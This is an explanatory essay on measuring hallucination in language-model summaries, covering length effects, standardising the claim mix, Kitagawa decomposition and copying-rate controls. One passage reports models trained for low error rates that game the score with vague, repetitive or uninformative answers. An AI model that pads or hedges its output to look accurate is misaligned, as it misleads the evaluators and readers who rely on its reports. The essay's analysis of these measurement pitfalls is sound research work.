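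The share of unsupported claims rose from 5.5% to 9.5% as the biographies grew from 100 to 500 words. This gradual rise may occur mostly because a more reliable opening makes up less of a longer biography. If the longer biographies begin with the same claims as the short ones and claims are spread evenly over the words, the error rate is 5.5% in the first 100 words, about 10.1% in the second 100 and about 10.6% in the next 300. The rate therefore nearly doubles after the opening but barely rises after that. Scores by sentence are consistent with this explanation, with 97.1% of claims supported in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in everything after the first.

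Some of the increase could come from the automatic checker marking true claims as errors. The checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of 786 claims. Longer biographies probably contain more obscure facts, which are harder to find on Wikipedia or in search results even when they are true.

*FActScore* (2023), an earlier study of biographies, found the same trend. It suggested that well-documented facts such as nationality and profession come first, and that early errors lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested versions of both ideas, along with the possibility that models become less accurate because they have more text to keep track of.

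They tested for error propagation in two ways. First, they marked each claim in a biography as right or wrong and measured how well one mark predicts later ones. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. Second, they changed the facts in a biography's first sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from both versions. The share of supported claims fell from 97.1% to 83.0% in the first sentence, but only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second. Over everything after the first sentence, it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that small errors cause few later ones. However, a wrong birthday implies almost nothing about the rest of someone's life, and a wrong profession might cause more errors.

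One experiment tested the effect of a longer text by having GPT-4o write a section on a person's early life, of varying length, followed by 200 words on the person's career. Only the career section was scored. As the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the share of supported claims in the career section fell from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life instead, the share rose from 92.5% to 92.8%.

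The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split equally between two topics, and combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. Support was always higher when the words were split between two topics. It was 88.3% against 86.0% for early life and career, and 85.4% against 82.5% for early life and personal life. The total length was the same, so length alone can't explain the difference. They conclude that support declines mainly because the model runs out of reliable facts.

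Models also answer a question less reliably when it is one of several. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), 16 fairly small models answered 3,000 factual questions one at a time and again in groups of five related questions. Almost all were more accurate when the questions were asked alone. Within the groups, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. The later questions might be harder, so the gap between the same questions asked alone and together is the fairest evidence of a length effect.

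The same models seemed to show much stronger error propagation than GPT-4o. After three wrong answers in a row, accuracy on the next question was 24%, compared with a baseline of 45%. After four right answers, it was 57%, compared with a baseline of 30%. ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum. But half of their topics came from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, and a run of wrong answers is also a sign that the topic is obscure. Zhao and colleagues' correlation removes that effect because it measures each claim against the average for its own biography. The two results may therefore be compatible, with hard topics causing most of the apparent momentum.

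### Which explanations apply to summaries

A model that summarises a document can take its facts from the source instead of its memory, but it can run out of source material. To write a 300-word summary of the Harwick bridge story, which has about 130 words, a model would have to repeat itself, add commentary or invent details. Belem and colleagues saw something similar when they first limited summaries to 300 words. Most models treated the limit as a target and wrote up to 200 words more than the reference summaries. Replacing the limit with a request to be concise and clear shortened the summaries by 50 to 150 words.

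Recent models still add facts when they rewrite short texts. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models rewrote doctors' replies to patients in a more empathetic tone. When the original was under 200 characters, the rewrites contained on average 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts. When it was over 600 characters, they contained about the same number. For every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of supported facts was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for short originals than for long ones. Gemini also added material to short replies, but between 90% and 95% of its facts were supported whatever the length.

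Running out of material can't explain the falls that Yang and colleagues found on their longest sources, because a summary of 800 or 900 words uses only a fraction of a text of more than 5,000. But the easy material may run out much sooner. A model that has already covered the main events has to turn to minor details, figures and qualifications, which it may be more likely to get wrong. This change in claim mix could happen at any length.

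The amount of text to keep track of may also matter more for summaries than for biographies. A model writing a biography has only its own earlier words to track, which Zhao and colleagues varied by a few hundred, whereas a model writing a summary must also keep returning to a source of thousands of words as its own text grows. Yang and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the model's next word. In Llama, the weights on the last sentence of the summary were nearly four times those on the first and middle sentences. In Mistral, which had no steady fall in faithfulness, all three were similar. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models drift from the source towards their own writing, but it is a correlation in two models, and they didn't test whether changing the attention removed the errors.

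A summariser can stop an error from propagating by checking the source again, which a model writing from memory can't do, but only if it reads the source correctly the second time. A model that has misunderstood who pays for the Harwick repairs may repeat the mistake whenever the subject comes up.

Researchers can test these explanations by comparing how much a prompt that shortens summaries lowers the per-claim hallucination rate on documents of different lengths. If padding is the problem, the rate should fall most on short documents, where models run out of material soonest. If models lose track of long sources, it should fall most on long documents.

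### Results that don't fit

Longer texts don't always contain a larger share of errors. Zhao and colleagues cite Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, as finding that longer descriptions do not lead to more hallucinations. That study examines image descriptions and also reports that nonexistent objects tend to appear late in them. Like Yang and colleagues' flat scores for long summaries, errors late in a text don't show whether longer texts are worse overall.

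The error rate can fall with length if the error comes first. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tracked the share of supported claims as answers got longer. When the key claim was wrong, the share started low and rose because the model added true background. If a summary first misstated the council's decision and then reported nine details correctly, its per-claim error rate would be 10%. Cutting it to the first two claims would raise the rate to 50%.

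A shorter summary can also have a higher hallucination rate because the task is harder. When Belem and colleagues told models to include only information that appeared in more than one document, the summaries became shorter, but the hallucination rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Models had difficulty identifying which points were shared, and including an unshared point now counted as an error.

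The main experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer evidence comes mostly from other tasks. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that models with longer answers were more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. It suggests that more capable models happen to write more. GPT-5.5 had the second-best score with only about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. Answers also had to satisfy every item on a marking list, which favours completeness. Comparing different models doesn't show what would happen if a single model wrote more.

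In *Lost in Stories* (2026), the number of contradictions in stories by recent models rose roughly in a straight line with length. If that line starts near zero, the number of errors per word is roughly constant. The correlation between length and errors ranged from 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.97 for DeepSeek V3.2-Exp. Researchers therefore can't safely apply a standard length penalty to every model, and need to measure how the error rate changes with length for the model and documents in question.

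### When the gain depends on where summaries stop

An intervention may help in one part of a summary and not in another, so its measured benefit can depend on the summaries' length even if they are equally long with and without it. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of improving Llama's long summaries of 7,000-token texts. AdaCAD adjusts the strength of context-aware decoding, described earlier, as the model writes. BooookScore's method summarises the source in chunks and then merges the results. LongWriter is a version of Llama fine-tuned to write long texts. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other figures.

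| Method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.722 |
| AdaCAD | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.766 |
| BooookScore | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.766 |
| LongWriter | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.752 |

(The scores for unmodified Llama match neither set of 7,000-token figures elsewhere in the paper, so they are best used only for comparison within this table.)

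AdaCAD improves each of the first four fifths of the summaries but leaves the last fifth at 0.64. Its gain over whole summaries is 0.044. The gain would have been 0.055 if every summary had stopped after four fifths, and 0.037 if the summaries had continued for another fifth at 0.64 in both conditions.

The difference is larger if the two conditions stop in different places. If AdaCAD also made the model stop four fifths of the way through the summary, while the unmodified model continued to the end, the measured gain would be 0.076. If only the unmodified model stopped early, the gain would be 0.024. The first gain is about three times the second, even though AdaCAD would be equally faithful at each point in the summary in both cases.

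Summary length can also change rankings. AdaCAD and BooookScore have the same average over whole summaries, but AdaCAD is ahead by 0.028 over the first four fifths and BooookScore is ahead by 0.11 in the last fifth. AdaCAD could therefore rank higher in a test with shorter summaries, and BooookScore could rank higher in one with longer summaries.

Dividing summaries into fifths can also hide a difference in length. On these texts, LongWriter's summaries averaged 3,291 words and unmodified Llama's averaged 834, so the first fifth of a LongWriter summary is about as long as the first four fifths of a Llama summary. Over those first 660 words or so, LongWriter scores 0.85 and Llama 0.74. LongWriter's lead shrinks from 0.11 to 0.03 over whole summaries, because its average includes about 2,500 words beyond the point where a typical Llama summary ends.

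## When the intervention changes which facts are stated

An intervention can lower the hallucination rate without changing the length of the summaries if the model switches to facts that are easier to get right, states the same facts more vaguely, or repeats a safe statement instead of making a risky one. In extreme cases, the output is so repetitive that it contains almost nothing a judge could call false.

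A few edits to the detailed summary of the Harwick bridge story show the effect. The original makes ten claims, two of them unsupported.

| Edit | Unsupported claims | Per-claim rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Drop the claim that the county pays the full bill and mention the footbridge instead | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Change "the county will pay the full repair bill" to "the county will help to pay" | 1 of 10 | 10% |
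| Add five rewordings of "the bridge will close" | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Replace the whole text with "the bridge will close", over and over | 0 | 0% |

None of the edited summaries tells the reader that the county pays half.

### Training that rewards safe content

Training a model for a low error rate can teach it to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers, which *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a common failure. In the paper, adding a reward for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's did not meaningfully raise the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly did raise it, but with a trade-off in accuracy.

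However, counting claims doesn't show whether their content has changed. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only the share of supported claims raised that share by 24.7 percentage points and also increased the number of supported claims. But the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some of the facts were less relevant. With another version of the reward, the model added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question, and it won only 36.9%. A reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept a 23.1-point gain in the share of supported claims, so most of the improvement did not depend on irrelevant material. Both studies are about answering questions, where a model can choose its facts more freely than in a summary.

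### Vague and repeated statements

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how much vague and repetitive writing can raise a score. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to write biographies full of obvious statements and, separately, biographies that repeat safe facts in different words. They then checked the claims against Wikipedia, with and without a filter that removes uninformative and duplicate claims.

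| Mistral's biographies | Supported, all claims | Supported, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Vague | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Without the filter, vague writing cut the share of unsupported claims from 46% to 17%. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 82.2% supported claims after the same training. The gain was much smaller for medical questions, where 83.4% of the claims in Mistral's ordinary answers were already supported. Vague writing added 0.2 percentage points there, and repetition added 3.9.

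Padding can also hide errors that remain in the text. Jiang and colleagues took biographies, made each supported claim false with probability one half, and appended vague or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones. The share of biographies with any error would not have fallen, because appending a true sentence leaves the false ones in place. It would fall if the model wrote vague sentences instead of specific ones.

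The filter keeps a set of claims in which no claim implies another. It also gives each claim a weight for how informative it is:

weight = −log P(claim | generic statements)

The generic statements are true of nearly any subject, such as "is a person" or "is famous". A claim that almost certainly follows from them has a weight close to zero, and in practice the filter leaves it out. This removes padding, but a model can still choose specific facts that are easy to get right, such as the Harwick closure date or the temporary footbridge, and these would pass the filter. Using the filter on news summaries would also require a different list of generic statements, since "the repairs will cost money" is uninformative about a bridge closure but doesn't follow from anything true of all people.

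The judge's instructions determine whether vagueness lowers the rate. The annotation rules described earlier accept broader terms. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which tests summaries of financial texts, gives its judge a list of ten kinds of hallucination that includes over-generalisation and the omission of qualifiers. It runs the judge twice and counts a summary as hallucinated if either run finds a hallucination. An intervention that made summaries vaguer could therefore lower the rate under the earlier rules and raise it under this list.

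There is good reason to treat a vague statement as an error when it covers cases the source does not. "People will still be able to cross during the closure" includes drivers, although the source reports this only about pedestrians and cyclists. "The county will help to pay" is harmless because it is weaker than the source but still follows from it.

### Steering a model into repetition

Repetition can also be a sign that an intervention has damaged the model. In the steering experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, most of the summaries in one condition contained repetition.

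They began with pairs of sentences about news articles, one supported by the article and one with an invented detail. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell the two apart at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. The probe's weights gave them a vector, which they added to the model's internal state at strengths between −60 and +60. At each strength, the model wrote 128 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. Each summary was 50 tokens long, or a little under 40 words.

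GPT-4.1 then read each article and summary and gave a single verdict, "hallucination" or "no hallucination". Separately, a text-matching program searched for phrases of at least five words that recurred almost verbatim.

At +60, 86% of summaries contained a hallucination and under 5% contained repetition. At −60 the figures were 35% and 84%, so at most 16% of the summaries, or about 20 of the 128, were free of repetition. The true number may be lower because the program ignores shorter loops. O'Neill and colleagues do not report how many of those 20 contained a hallucination. About 45 summaries did overall, which could include all of the 20 or none of them. At +60, so few summaries contained repetition that the hallucination rate among the rest must be between about 85% and 91%.

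Fewer distinct claims could explain the whole gap between the two strengths. Suppose that 28% of claims are unsupported at both. The formula for the any-error rate then implies that 86% of summaries with six different claims would contain an error, compared with 35% if looping text cut the number of different claims to about 1.3. The real per-claim rates may well have differed, but one verdict per summary isn't enough to tell whether they did.

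Another result suggests that the direction itself partly represents repetition. A similar probe, trained on the larger Gemma-2-9B, scored a million passages of unrelated text. The lowest-scoring passages, which should be the least hallucinated, consistently contained repeated phrases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pushing a model one way along this direction makes it write summaries full of hallucinations, but weak evidence that pushing it the other way makes it more faithful.

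### Steering for sentiment and for readability

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) used steering to change the character of summaries and checked whether it caused errors as a side effect. They steered 13 models for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. For the first three, they found directions that favour a given topic or tone, and for readability, one that leads from complex to simple wording. They then counted contradictions of the source by hand in a random sample of 25 news summaries per setting. These are the counts for Llama 3.2 1B, where a strength of zero means no steering.

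| Property | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The larger Llama 3.1 8B made fewer errors. It had one contradiction without steering, three when steered towards negative sentiment, four when steered towards positive sentiment, and two when steered towards complex wording.

Braun and colleagues' explanation is that changing a summary's sentiment requires changing its content, while changing its readability mostly affects style. In one example, the source article is about the airline Finnair, which had wrongly said that it did not fly over Ukraine. The unsteered summary reports that people criticised the airline on social media, while the positively steered one says it was praised for reassuring its passengers.

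The explanation is plausible, but the numbers are too small to establish it. The small model made 19 contradictions in 50 summaries steered for sentiment and 12 in 50 steered for readability. Braun and colleagues call the rate for sentiment significantly higher, but chance could easily produce a difference of seven between counts this small.

As they steered harder, they saw invented facts first and then repetition. GPT-5 mini rated the summaries' faithfulness at 0.93 out of 1 without steering, but at only 0.33 and 0.37 at strengths of −5 and +5, where the text was highly repetitive. O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite, with the lowest hallucination rate where repetition was most common. The difference may come from the judges' instructions. GPT-5 mini graded how faithful and accurate a summary was, so it could give broken text a low grade. O'Neill and colleagues' judge, GPT-4.1, looked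 only for unsupported information, and a text that repeats one true sentence has none.

### Holding the claim mix constant

Demographers use direct standardisation to compare rates between groups with different compositions. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if its people are less likely to die at every age. Direct standardisation corrects for this by applying each country's death rates by age to one standard population. *Age Standardization in Health Statistics* (Katanoda, Bray and colleagues, 2026) traces the method back to 1844. *Direct standardization method according to Robson classification for comparison of cesarean rates* uses groups of births instead of ages, so that a hospital with many complicated cases doesn't appear to perform caesareans too readily.

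For summaries, the categories are kinds of claim. If rₖ is the share of unsupported claims of kind k, and wₖ is the share of that kind in the chosen standard mix, then

standardised rate = Σ wₖ × rₖ

Suppose a researcher sorts claims into easy ones, such as what happened and when, and hard ones, such as who is responsible for what. The table shows the results per 100 claims with the ordinary prompt and a new one.

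| Kind of claim | Ordinary prompt: claims | Unsupported | New prompt: claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 1.0% | 90 | 1.5% |
| Hard | 40 | 10.0% | 10 | 12.0% |
| All | 100 | 4.6% | 100 | 2.55% |

The overall rate falls by nearly half because the model now makes a quarter as many hard claims, even though it has become worse at both kinds of claim (Simpson's paradox).

The new prompt does worse whichever prompt's mix of facts is used as the standard. With the ordinary prompt's mix, the new prompt's rate is 0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 12%, or 5.7%, compared with 4.6% for the ordinary prompt. With the new prompt's mix, the rates are 2.55% for the new prompt and 1.9% for the ordinary one.

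The crude rate of 2.55% still correctly describes what readers get, as does the fall in supported hard claims from 36 to 8.8 per 100. A standardised rate doesn't capture that loss, so measuring it requires a score that penalises omission.

### Choosing the standard mix

When the error rate rises for every kind of claim, as it does here, the new prompt has a higher standardised rate whatever standard mix of claims is used. The choice of mix matters when error rates fall for some kinds of claim and rise for others. If the new prompt had cut the error rate on easy claims to 0.5% but raised the rate on hard claims to 12%, its standardised rate would be lower than the old prompt's if hard claims made up less than 20% of the standard mix, and higher if they made up more.

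Health statistics have the same problem. Katanoda and colleagues report that South Korea's suicide rate in 2010 was 35 per 100,000, the highest in the OECD, when calculated with the OECD's standard population. With the World Health Organization's younger standard population, it was 27.9, and Korea ranked 12th in the world. In a comparison of breast cancer rates between Korean regions, one region fell from first to 12th when researchers replaced the standard population from 2000 with one from 2020.

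For a test of a single intervention, the ordinary prompt's mix is a natural standard because it shows how the model would do if it kept writing about the same kinds of facts. Someone comparing many models might prefer the mix of important facts in the sources, which doesn't depend on how any one model writes. Either way, publishing the rate for each kind of claim helps, because an overall rate can hide differences between groups. Katanoda and colleagues give an example in which the overall death rate from colorectal cancer among American men over 30 was falling more slowly, while the rate for those aged 30 to 54 had been rising since 2005.

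### Splitting the change into two parts

Standardisation gives a fairer comparison but doesn't say how much of the original fall came from the mix. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formulas. Let s be a kind's share of the claims, r its error rate, and A and B the two conditions:

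part from rates = Σ ½(sA + sB) × (rB − rA)

part from mix = Σ ½(rA + rB) × (sB − sA)

Each part changes either the shares of easy and hard claims or their error rates, and holds the other at its average over the two conditions. In the example, easy claims average 75% of all claims and have an average error rate of 1.25%, while hard claims average 25% and have an average error rate of 11%.

| | From rates | From mix |
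|---|---|---|
| Easy claims | 0.75 × 0.5 = +0.375 | 1.25 × 0.3 = +0.375 |
| Hard claims | 0.25 × 2.0 = +0.500 | 11 × (−0.3) = −3.300 |
| Total | +0.875 | −2.925 |

The two totals add up to −2.05 percentage points, which is the whole change in the rate from 4.6% to 2.55%. Worse handling of claims would have raised the rate by 0.875 points, but the shift towards easy claims lowered it by 2.925.

Kitagawa also described a version with three parts. Changing only the rates while keeping the ordinary prompt's mix adds 1.1 points, and changing only the mix while keeping the ordinary prompt's rates subtracts 2.7. The remaining −0.45 is an interaction, which arises because the rate rose most for the claims that the model now makes less often. The two-part version splits this interaction equally between its parts by convention, so a researcher who reports only two parts should at least check that the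 interaction is small.

The method needs only the error rate and share of each kind of claim, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out. A reader could apply it to someone else's study without seeing the summaries, if the study reported those figures.

### Who defines the kinds of claim

Standardisation requires a scheme that sorts every claim, right or wrong, but most existing schemes sort only errors. For example, the categories in *From Tokens to Semantics* include entity swaps, numerical errors and invented causes. A correct claim can't be an entity swap, so these categories give the number of errors of each type but not the number of claims to divide it by.

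A claim type's share of errors depends on how common that type is as well as how often it is wrong, so it isn't an error rate. *CHI* (2026) reports that quantities account for 39.2% of hallucinations in financial summaries and for less than 20% in news, medical and legal ones. Financial summaries probably contain more numbers, so the higher share doesn't show that models are worse at financial numbers. If 60% of the claims in financial summaries were about quantities, those claims would be less than half as likely to be wrong as the other claims.

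The types of error also depend on the model. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated statements from the more capable models in their test and found that wrong entities and wrong predicates (what someone did or what happened) were common. Of the 17 errors that added something absent from the source, 11 came from one small model, OLMo 7B. A scheme based on one model's mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to where another model is likely to make mistakes.

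Whoever sorts the claims should not know which condition they came from or whether the judge accepted them. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call a claim hard because the model got it wrong.

Vague claims are also a problem because the result depends on how they are sorted. Sorting by wording makes "the county will help to pay" an easy claim, so a prompt that produces more such claims has changed the mix. Sorting by the source fact it refers to makes it a correct claim about who pays, which is a hard subject, so the same prompt seems to have improved the model's handling of hard facts. Sorting by wording is safer if the aim is to avoid mistaking vagueness for accuracy. It is also the only option for invented claims, such as Price's warning about lost trade, which have no corresponding fact in the source.

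### Empty and nearly empty categories

If the new prompt led the model to make no hard claims, the error rate for hard claims would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Replacing it with zero would give a standardised rate of 0.9%, but would treat the model as perfect on claims it no longer makes. The researcher can merge categories, but the difference in the mix of claims would then affect the comparison again to some extent. The researcher can also compare only the easy claims, but the result would apply only to those.

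A regression model can estimate the missing figure, but only by making an assumption. *Standardisation of rates using logistic regression* compares this approach with the direct method. The simplest logistic regression would assume that the new prompt multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor for every kind of claim. In the example, that factor is about 1.5 for easy claims. Applying it to hard claims would give an error rate of 14%, but the actual rate was 12%.

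Small categories make the result imprecise even when they aren't empty. If nₖ is the number of claims of kind k, the standard error of a standardised rate is

√( Σ wₖ² × rₖ(1 − rₖ) ÷ nₖ )

The standard errors here assume that errors are independent, so the real uncertainty is usually larger. With 1,000 claims per condition, the new prompt's summaries would contain only 100 hard claims, but these would carry 40% of the weight in the standardised rate. That rate, 5.7%, would therefore have a standard error of 1.3 points. The crude fall of 2.05 points would be about two and a half times its standard error, so it would look convincing. The standardised rise of 1.1 points would be smaller than its standard error of 1.5. The researcher could tell that the crude improvement disappears once the mix is held constant, but not whether the model had become worse. Detecting the rise would take about 7,000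 claims per condition.

Morris, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data*, simulated disease statistics with 19 age groups to find out when such rates become unusable. They advise against giving a standardised rate when there are fewer than 10 events in total. Having no events in some groups did not in itself make the confidence intervals inaccurate. But their groups contained thousands of people, so a group without events still provided evidence of a low rate, whereas four hard claims without an error provide almost none. A test with 100 claims per condition would also fall well short of the 10-event minimum, since the new prompt would produce only two or three errors.

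### Differences in difficulty within a category

The split between rates and mix is only as good as the categories. Suppose the 40 hard claims made with the ordinary prompt consist of 20 about dates, 5% of them unsupported, and 20 about what people said, 15% of them unsupported. A different intervention makes the model leave out the claims about what people said and changes nothing else. The model now makes 80 claims, and the overall unsupported rate falls from 4.6% to 2.0%.

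| Categories used | From rates | From mix |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard | −1.625 | −0.975 |
| Easy, dates and what people said | 0 | −2.6 |

With two categories, most of the improvement appears to come from better handling of hard claims, because their error rate has dropped from 10% to 5%. With three, all of it comes from the mix, which is correct. (The rate for what people said is undefined after the intervention, so the second line assumes that it stayed at 15%.)

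The same weakness affects the more general Oaxaca–Blinder method, which uses regression and can include continuous measures, such as the distance between the relevant sentences in the source. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the method to ethnic and gender differences in the UK, notes that the part not explained by measured characteristics also includes the effect of unobserved ones. In a test of summaries, the part attributed to rates will include any difference in difficulty that the categories don't capture.

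Comparing hallucination rates within categories of claims is likely to make interventions that make a model cautious look better than they are. If the model drops the claims it is least sure of, and its confidence is at all correlated with accuracy, the claims that remain in each category will be easier to get right than the ones it used to make. Finer categories reduce the problem but leave fewer claims in each. Comparing only the facts that the model states both with and without the intervention avoids the need for categories, but it ignores every fact that the intervention added or removed.

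## When the intervention makes summaries copy more of the source

Summaries from two conditions can state the same facts at the same length and still have different hallucination rates, because one set copies more of the source's wording. Suppose 0.5% of the claims a model copies are unsupported, compared with 4% of those it puts in its own words. If the model copies 40 of every 100 claims with its ordinary prompt, its per-claim hallucination rate is 2.6%. If a new prompt makes it copy 80, the rate falls to 1.2%, even though the model rewords no more accurately than before.

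### Why copied text is rarely unfaithful

A sentence copied word for word from the source can't introduce a wrong name or figure, so errors can arise only from how the copied sentences are combined. For example, if a summary of the Harwick story put "It expects the bridge to reopen after about eight months" right after the sentence about the inspection, "it" would seem to refer to the inspection instead of the council.

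Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how common such errors are by having people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had assembled from pieces of CNN/DailyMail articles. One article reports that an Indian army team plans to collect the thousands of pounds of rubbish that climbers leave on Mount Everest, and mentions that more than 200 people have died trying to reach the top. One summary joined pieces of this article so that the climbers seemed to have died cleaning up the rubbish.

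The annotators found problems in 30.3% of the summaries, but most were incomplete references or misleading selections. Most definitions don't count these as hallucinations because the source still supports the words. A pronoun or similar expression referred to the wrong thing in 3.9% of summaries, and 1.1% falsely connected statements. At most 5% of the summaries therefore contained something the source did not support. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) cites studies that found unfaithful content in around 30% of summaries by models of the time that wrote their own sentences.

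Copying is less safe when the copied pieces are short. Durmus and colleagues give the example of an article about a woman who was born on March 5, 1898 and died a few weeks after her 117th birthday. A model wrote a false sentence using only words from the article: "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898."

### Measuring how much a summary copies

The most common measures come from *Newsroom* (2018), by Grusky, Naaman and Artzi. A program finds the fragments of a summary, from single words to whole passages, that also appear in the source. If |f| is the number of words in a fragment and |S| the number in the summary, then

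copying rate = Σ |f| ÷ |S|

density = Σ |f|² ÷ |S|

Density is the average length of the copied fragment each summary word belongs to, with new words counted as zero. A 10-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words has a copying rate of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) ÷ 10, or 2.5. If the seven copied words formed a single fragment, the copying rate would be the same but the density would be 4.9.

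Another common measure is the share of novel n-grams, which are sequences of n words in the summary that never occur in the source. The table applies all three measures to earlier examples, counting "Harwick's" as a new word.

| Text | Copying rate | Density | Novel two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief Harwick summary | 100% | 27 | 0% |
| First sentence of the detailed Harwick summary | 73% | 1.9 | 64% |
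| False sentence about the oldest person | 100% | 5.2 | 11% |

The copying rate doesn't distinguish the brief Harwick summary, a straight quotation, from the false sentence. It is also high for the detailed summary's opening, which rewords nearly everything it can, because words like "to" and "for" and names like "Mill Lane" count as copied. Density separates the three texts better but has no fixed upper limit, since for a summary that is one long quotation it equals its word count.

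*Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a score called MINT, which runs from 0% for a pure copy to 100% for entirely new wording. It is based on five measures of overlap. Four are the shares of the summary's single words, word pairs, triples and four-word sequences that occur in the source. The fifth is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the summary's length. MINT is one minus the harmonic mean of these five numbers.

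In one example from Dreyer and colleagues, a 15-word sentence about a court differs from the source only in using "decision" for "verdict" and "that" for "which". The five shares are 87%, 71%, 54%, 33% and 87%, with a harmonic mean of 58%. MINT is therefore about 42%, before a smoothing step that they apply to the counts. Substituting two synonyms is enough to raise MINT almost halfway up its scale, so a MINT of 50% doesn't mean that a model has reworded half of its text.

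These measures also depend on the length of the source, since a longer document contains more of the words a model might use anyway. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, point out that the usual measure, the share of novel words, ignores this. Figures in *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) suggest that the effect is large. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised scientific papers from their abstracts, 78% of the word fragments it produced also occurred in the input, compared with 95% when it worked from the full text. Copying rates are therefore comparable only between conditions that use the same documents.

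### A control curve for copying

In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues tested whether methods for improving faithfulness do better than a model that just copies more. They used BART, a summarisation model very small by current standards, and the Gigaword collection, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence. They sorted about four million training examples by how much the human-written headline copied from that sentence, divided them into quarters and fine-tuned a separate BART model on each quarter. They also fine-tuned a baseline model on all the examples.

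Three annotators judged whether each of 200 headlines per model was faithful. A model's faithfulness score is the average share who said yes.

| Training headlines | Copying rate | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Q1, least copying | 50.25% | 71.83% |
| Q2 | 60.57% | 79.50% |
| Q3 | 73.64% | 86.67% |
| Q4, most copying | 86.94% | 89.17% |

None of these four models was trained for faithfulness, yet the faithfulness score rises by more than 17 points from Q1 to Q4. Joining the four points gives a control curve, which shows how faithful a plain BART model is at each copying rate. Ladhak and colleagues count a method as better only if it lies above the curve.

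One of the methods they tested, Loss Truncation, drops the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict. It raised faithfulness from the baseline's 83.33% to 87.17%, but the copying rate also rose, from 76.12% to 79.55%. That rate lies between those of Q3 and Q4, so the control value is

86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64) ÷ (86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) = 87.8

Loss Truncation scores 0.6 points below this, so it shows no gain over the control. The same calculation is possible for the other systems. DAE trains only on the words that a factuality detector classifies as factual. The selector collects the headlines from all four quartile models, discards those that a trained detector classifies as unfaithful, and picks the remaining headline that copies least from the source.

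| System | Copying rate | Faithfulness | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.12% | 83.33% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| DAE | 78.23% | 86.33% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.55% | 87.17% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Selector | 64.58% | 84.17% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

The selector copies less than the baseline and is slightly more faithful, which shows that faithfulness can improve without more copying. It also lies above the curve on Wikihow, a collection of how-to articles, as does DAE.

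Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from earlier methods comes from extra copying. The Gigaword figures don't quite establish this, because the baseline is 3.8 points below the curve. Along the curve, the increase in copying from the baseline to Loss Truncation adds only 0.6 points, but Loss Truncation's measured gain was 3.8. The comparison shows that a plain model trained on suitable headlines would have done at least as well as Loss Truncation.

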